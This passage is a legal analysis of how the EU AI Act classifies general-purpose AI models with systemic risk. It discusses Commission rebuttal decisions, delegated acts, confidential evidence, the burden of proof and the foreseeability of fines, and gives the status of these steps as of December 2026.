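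A Commission decision on a rebuttal or a designation binds only the provider that receives it. It could still become the first official statement of which models are the most advanced, because the Commission has to give reasons. For example, if it rejected a rebuttal because the model matched the weakest of eight named models, other providers would want to read the decision. Paragraph 36 of the guidelines commits the Commission to giving reasons but doesn't mention publication.

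A delegated act would apply to every provider. It could change the compute threshold or add benchmarks, but it couldn't change the definition in Article 3(64), because the power in Article 51(3) doesn't cover definitions. Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the EU Treaties also limit delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law.

The Commission could decide that a score of 80% on some benchmark indicates high-impact capabilities, as long as 80% reflected what the most advanced models can do. If most general-purpose models could reach that score, a provider could ask the courts to annul the decision. The Commission would still have a lot of discretion, since the Act doesn't fix how many models count as the most advanced. Its choice of score would determine which models are in the group, so it wouldn't have to name them.

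### The scientific panel and the courts

The scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. Article 90(1) allows this when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level (point (a)) or meets the conditions in Article 51 (point (b)). Article 52(4) mentions only point (a) alerts as a basis for designation, although point (b) fits a model that matches the most advanced ones. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and doesn't have to act on an alert.

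A provider can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court, normally within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National courts can also ask the Court of Justice what the Act means. EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude on technical assessments, such as whether two sets of test results are close enough to count as a match. But they decide questions of law for themselves, such as whether internal models count or what "recorded" means.

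Courts could also disagree with the Commission about safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model with high-impact capabilities might pose no systemic risk because its guardrails are near-perfect, and that the Act shouldn't classify such a model as having systemic risk. The Commission rejects such arguments in paragraph 40 of its guidelines, but a court doesn't have to do the same.

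Lawyers on both sides will probably consult the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which the Institute for Law & AI and a Cambridge research centre launched in April 2026. It is the first scholarly commentary devoted only to these provisions, but has no legal force. It began with Chapter V, which includes Articles 51 and 52 but not the definition in Article 3(64). Its stated aim is to set out the strongest arguments on each side, though contributors say so when they prefer one reading.

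### What had happened by December 2026

| Possible step | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold or on benchmarks | none known; the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP |
| Public consultation on such an act | none known |
| Official list of models with systemic risk | none known, although Article 52(6) requires one |
| Decision on a rebuttal | none known |
| Designation of a model | none known |
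| Alert from the scientific panel | none known |
| Court case on Article 3(64) | none known |
| Revised guidelines | none known; the version of July 2025 still stands |

The Commission has been considering a new threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, so the decision isn't purely technical. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

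In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. The procedural rules for enforcement were at the top of the list, and the Commission adopted them in July. Carey had expected the Commission to use delegated acts often, because training compute grows quickly. More than two years after the Act entered into force, there is no sign that the Commission has used its power under Article 51(3).

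The Commission's failure to publish the list is harder to excuse, because the Act requires it to. The Commission has to protect trade secrets in doing so, but the name of a model on sale to the public isn't a secret.

The AI Office probably has a working list already. Mätzler reports that on 24 August 2026 the Office sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk. To do that, it needed at least a provisional view of which providers those were.

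Publishing the list wouldn't settle which models belong to the reference set, because a model can be listed for its compute or its impact alone. But it would help companies that modify other developers' models, since a large enough change to a model with high-impact capabilities can trigger a duty to notify. Without a published list, these companies have to find out for themselves whether the original model has high-impact capabilities.

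### The burden of proof

The provider bears the burden of proof in a rebuttal, and under the guidelines its arguments must "manifestly" call the compute presumption into question. That word isn't in Article 52, but it is in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, which has a very similar rebuttal procedure. The thresholds in that law concern a company's own turnover, market value and user numbers, which the company knows best, whereas an AI provider rebutting the presumption has to compare its model with its competitors' models.

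A provider can compare its model with released rivals on public benchmarks by buying access to them and running the same tests, or by using results from independent testers. The European Commission also advises providers to include technical details, which are much harder to compare. A provider can report that its model has 100 billion parameters, but it can't show that this is few by current standards if its rivals keep their figures secret.

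The provider also doesn't know how many rival models the Commission counts among the most advanced. To be safe, it would have to compare its model with the third-best, sixth-best, twelfth-best and so on, and its case would get weaker with each step.

Before the Commission rejects a rebuttal, it has to give the provider a draft decision and a chance to respond. If the draft names the models used for comparison, the provider can finally address those models, though it would be fairer to name them at the start.

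Splitting the burden of proof would also be fair. The provider should prove what its own model can do and show how it compares with rival models on public tests. If the gap is wide, the Commission should have to produce any further evidence about the rival models, because only the Commission can demand it from their providers.

### Confidential evidence about other models

The AI Office may hold unpublished test results from a provider's rivals, and these could count for or against the provider. Article 78 requires the Office to protect business secrets.

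Suppose a provider's model scores 72% on a benchmark, which is below the 78% public score of the weakest model in the reference set. But the AI Office has an internal document from that weakest model's developer, showing that test questions leaked into the training data and that the model scored 70% on a clean test. On that evidence the provider's model qualifies, but the provider can't check the document.

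Now suppose the rival's public score is 70%, but its developer has privately measured 78% with a better prompt. If private results count, a record of that result would help the provider win its case, but the provider may never learn that the record exists.

The implementing regulation contains detailed rules on confidential documents. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the European Commission is considering a fine, the rules work like this:

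- The provider can see every document that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, without the business secrets, and has at least 21 days to respond.
- A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not share it with the provider. The Commission's own internal documents stay closed to them.
- In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence.

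These rules cover model evaluations and fines, not rebuttals or designations under Article 52. For a rejected rebuttal, the guidelines refer only to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the rights to be heard and to access the file, subject to confidentiality. The guidelines don't explain what happens when access and confidentiality conflict.

The Commission can probably rely on confidential evidence in a rebuttal if it tells the provider enough to respond. A summary that gives the benchmark, the test conditions and an approximate score, but not the rival's code or training methods, might be enough. A decision based mainly on a document that neither the provider nor its outside advisers can see would be much harder to defend in court. The procedure for fines is a good model that the Commission could follow.

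Even that procedure might not uncover the helpful document in the second example, because the advisers can see only the file for the provider's own case. If the AI Office received the rival's private result in a separate inquiry and never added it to that file, the advisers wouldn't find it.

The Commission could avoid most of these problems by testing released rivals itself and giving the provider the results. It would need only an ordinary customer account to run the tests. Models with restricted access, such as Claude Mythos 5, would still be difficult to test, because the Commission would need the developer's cooperation or its own formal powers.

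### Can a fine depend on a standard that providers can't check?

A company should be able to find out in advance whether it is breaking the law, especially if it could face a fine. Article 3(64) makes this difficult, because the models in the group are unknown and the level of capability that counts as high-impact changes when better models come out.

Carey calls the definition "recursive" because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with existing ones. The legislators also used past models to set thresholds that are supposed to govern future ones. In Carey's view, they put off the real decision, and the law now offers only a kind of procedural predictability, in which companies know who can change the standard and how, but not what it will be.

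This criticism is right that no one has decided which models are in the group, but it is too harsh on the definition. If a university admitted everyone who did as well as last year's ten best applicants, candidates would understand the rule once they saw those ten results. Article 3(64) could work the same way if the Commission published a list of the models it counts as the most advanced.

The main counterargument is that a technical standard needs to be flexible. Carey gives the example of an EU rule that set the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, in line with the science of the time. Experts later questioned the rule because catching the large fish left a poorer genetic stock. A fixed list of AI models from 2024 would have become outdated much faster.

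The Court of Justice also tolerates some vagueness. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, it accepted that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to work out the consequences, particularly when the company is a professional in its field. But legal advice can't give a provider access to a rival's private test results.

How serious the problem is depends on the provider's situation:

| Situation | Can the provider know whether it has the extra duties? |
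|---|---|
| Model above 10^25 FLOP, no rebuttal | yes, from its own compute |
| Model above 10^25 FLOP, rebuttal pending | yes, because a rebuttal doesn't suspend the duties |
| Model designated under Annex XIII | yes, because the duties start when the Commission informs the provider |
| Model below 10^25 FLOP with results close to the leaders' | no |

So the objection mainly concerns efficient models, whose developers may be small. The Commission believes the duties start as soon as a model meets the definition. If that is right, the developer of an efficient model could be breaking the law for months without knowing it.

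Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, or 75% of its turnover. A fine that large would almost certainly be disproportionate, but the company couldn't rely on the 3% figure to cap its fine.

The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. That should protect a developer that carefully compared its model with public results but narrowly crossed an unpublished threshold. But in *Schenker* (2013), a case about a cartel of Austrian freight companies, the Court of Justice held that a company can't escape a fine just because its lawyers wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. If the Court took the same approach here, a developer might have a better excuse for misjudging a rival's test results, a mistake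 of fact, than for misjudging how many models the law counts as the most advanced.

The Commission could fix this and keep its flexibility by adopting a benchmark score through a delegated act, announcing each change some months ahead, and applying the new score only from then on. Until it does, it would be fairer to add efficient models to the group by designation, so that their developers know when the duties start, and to fine only developers that fail to comply after that.
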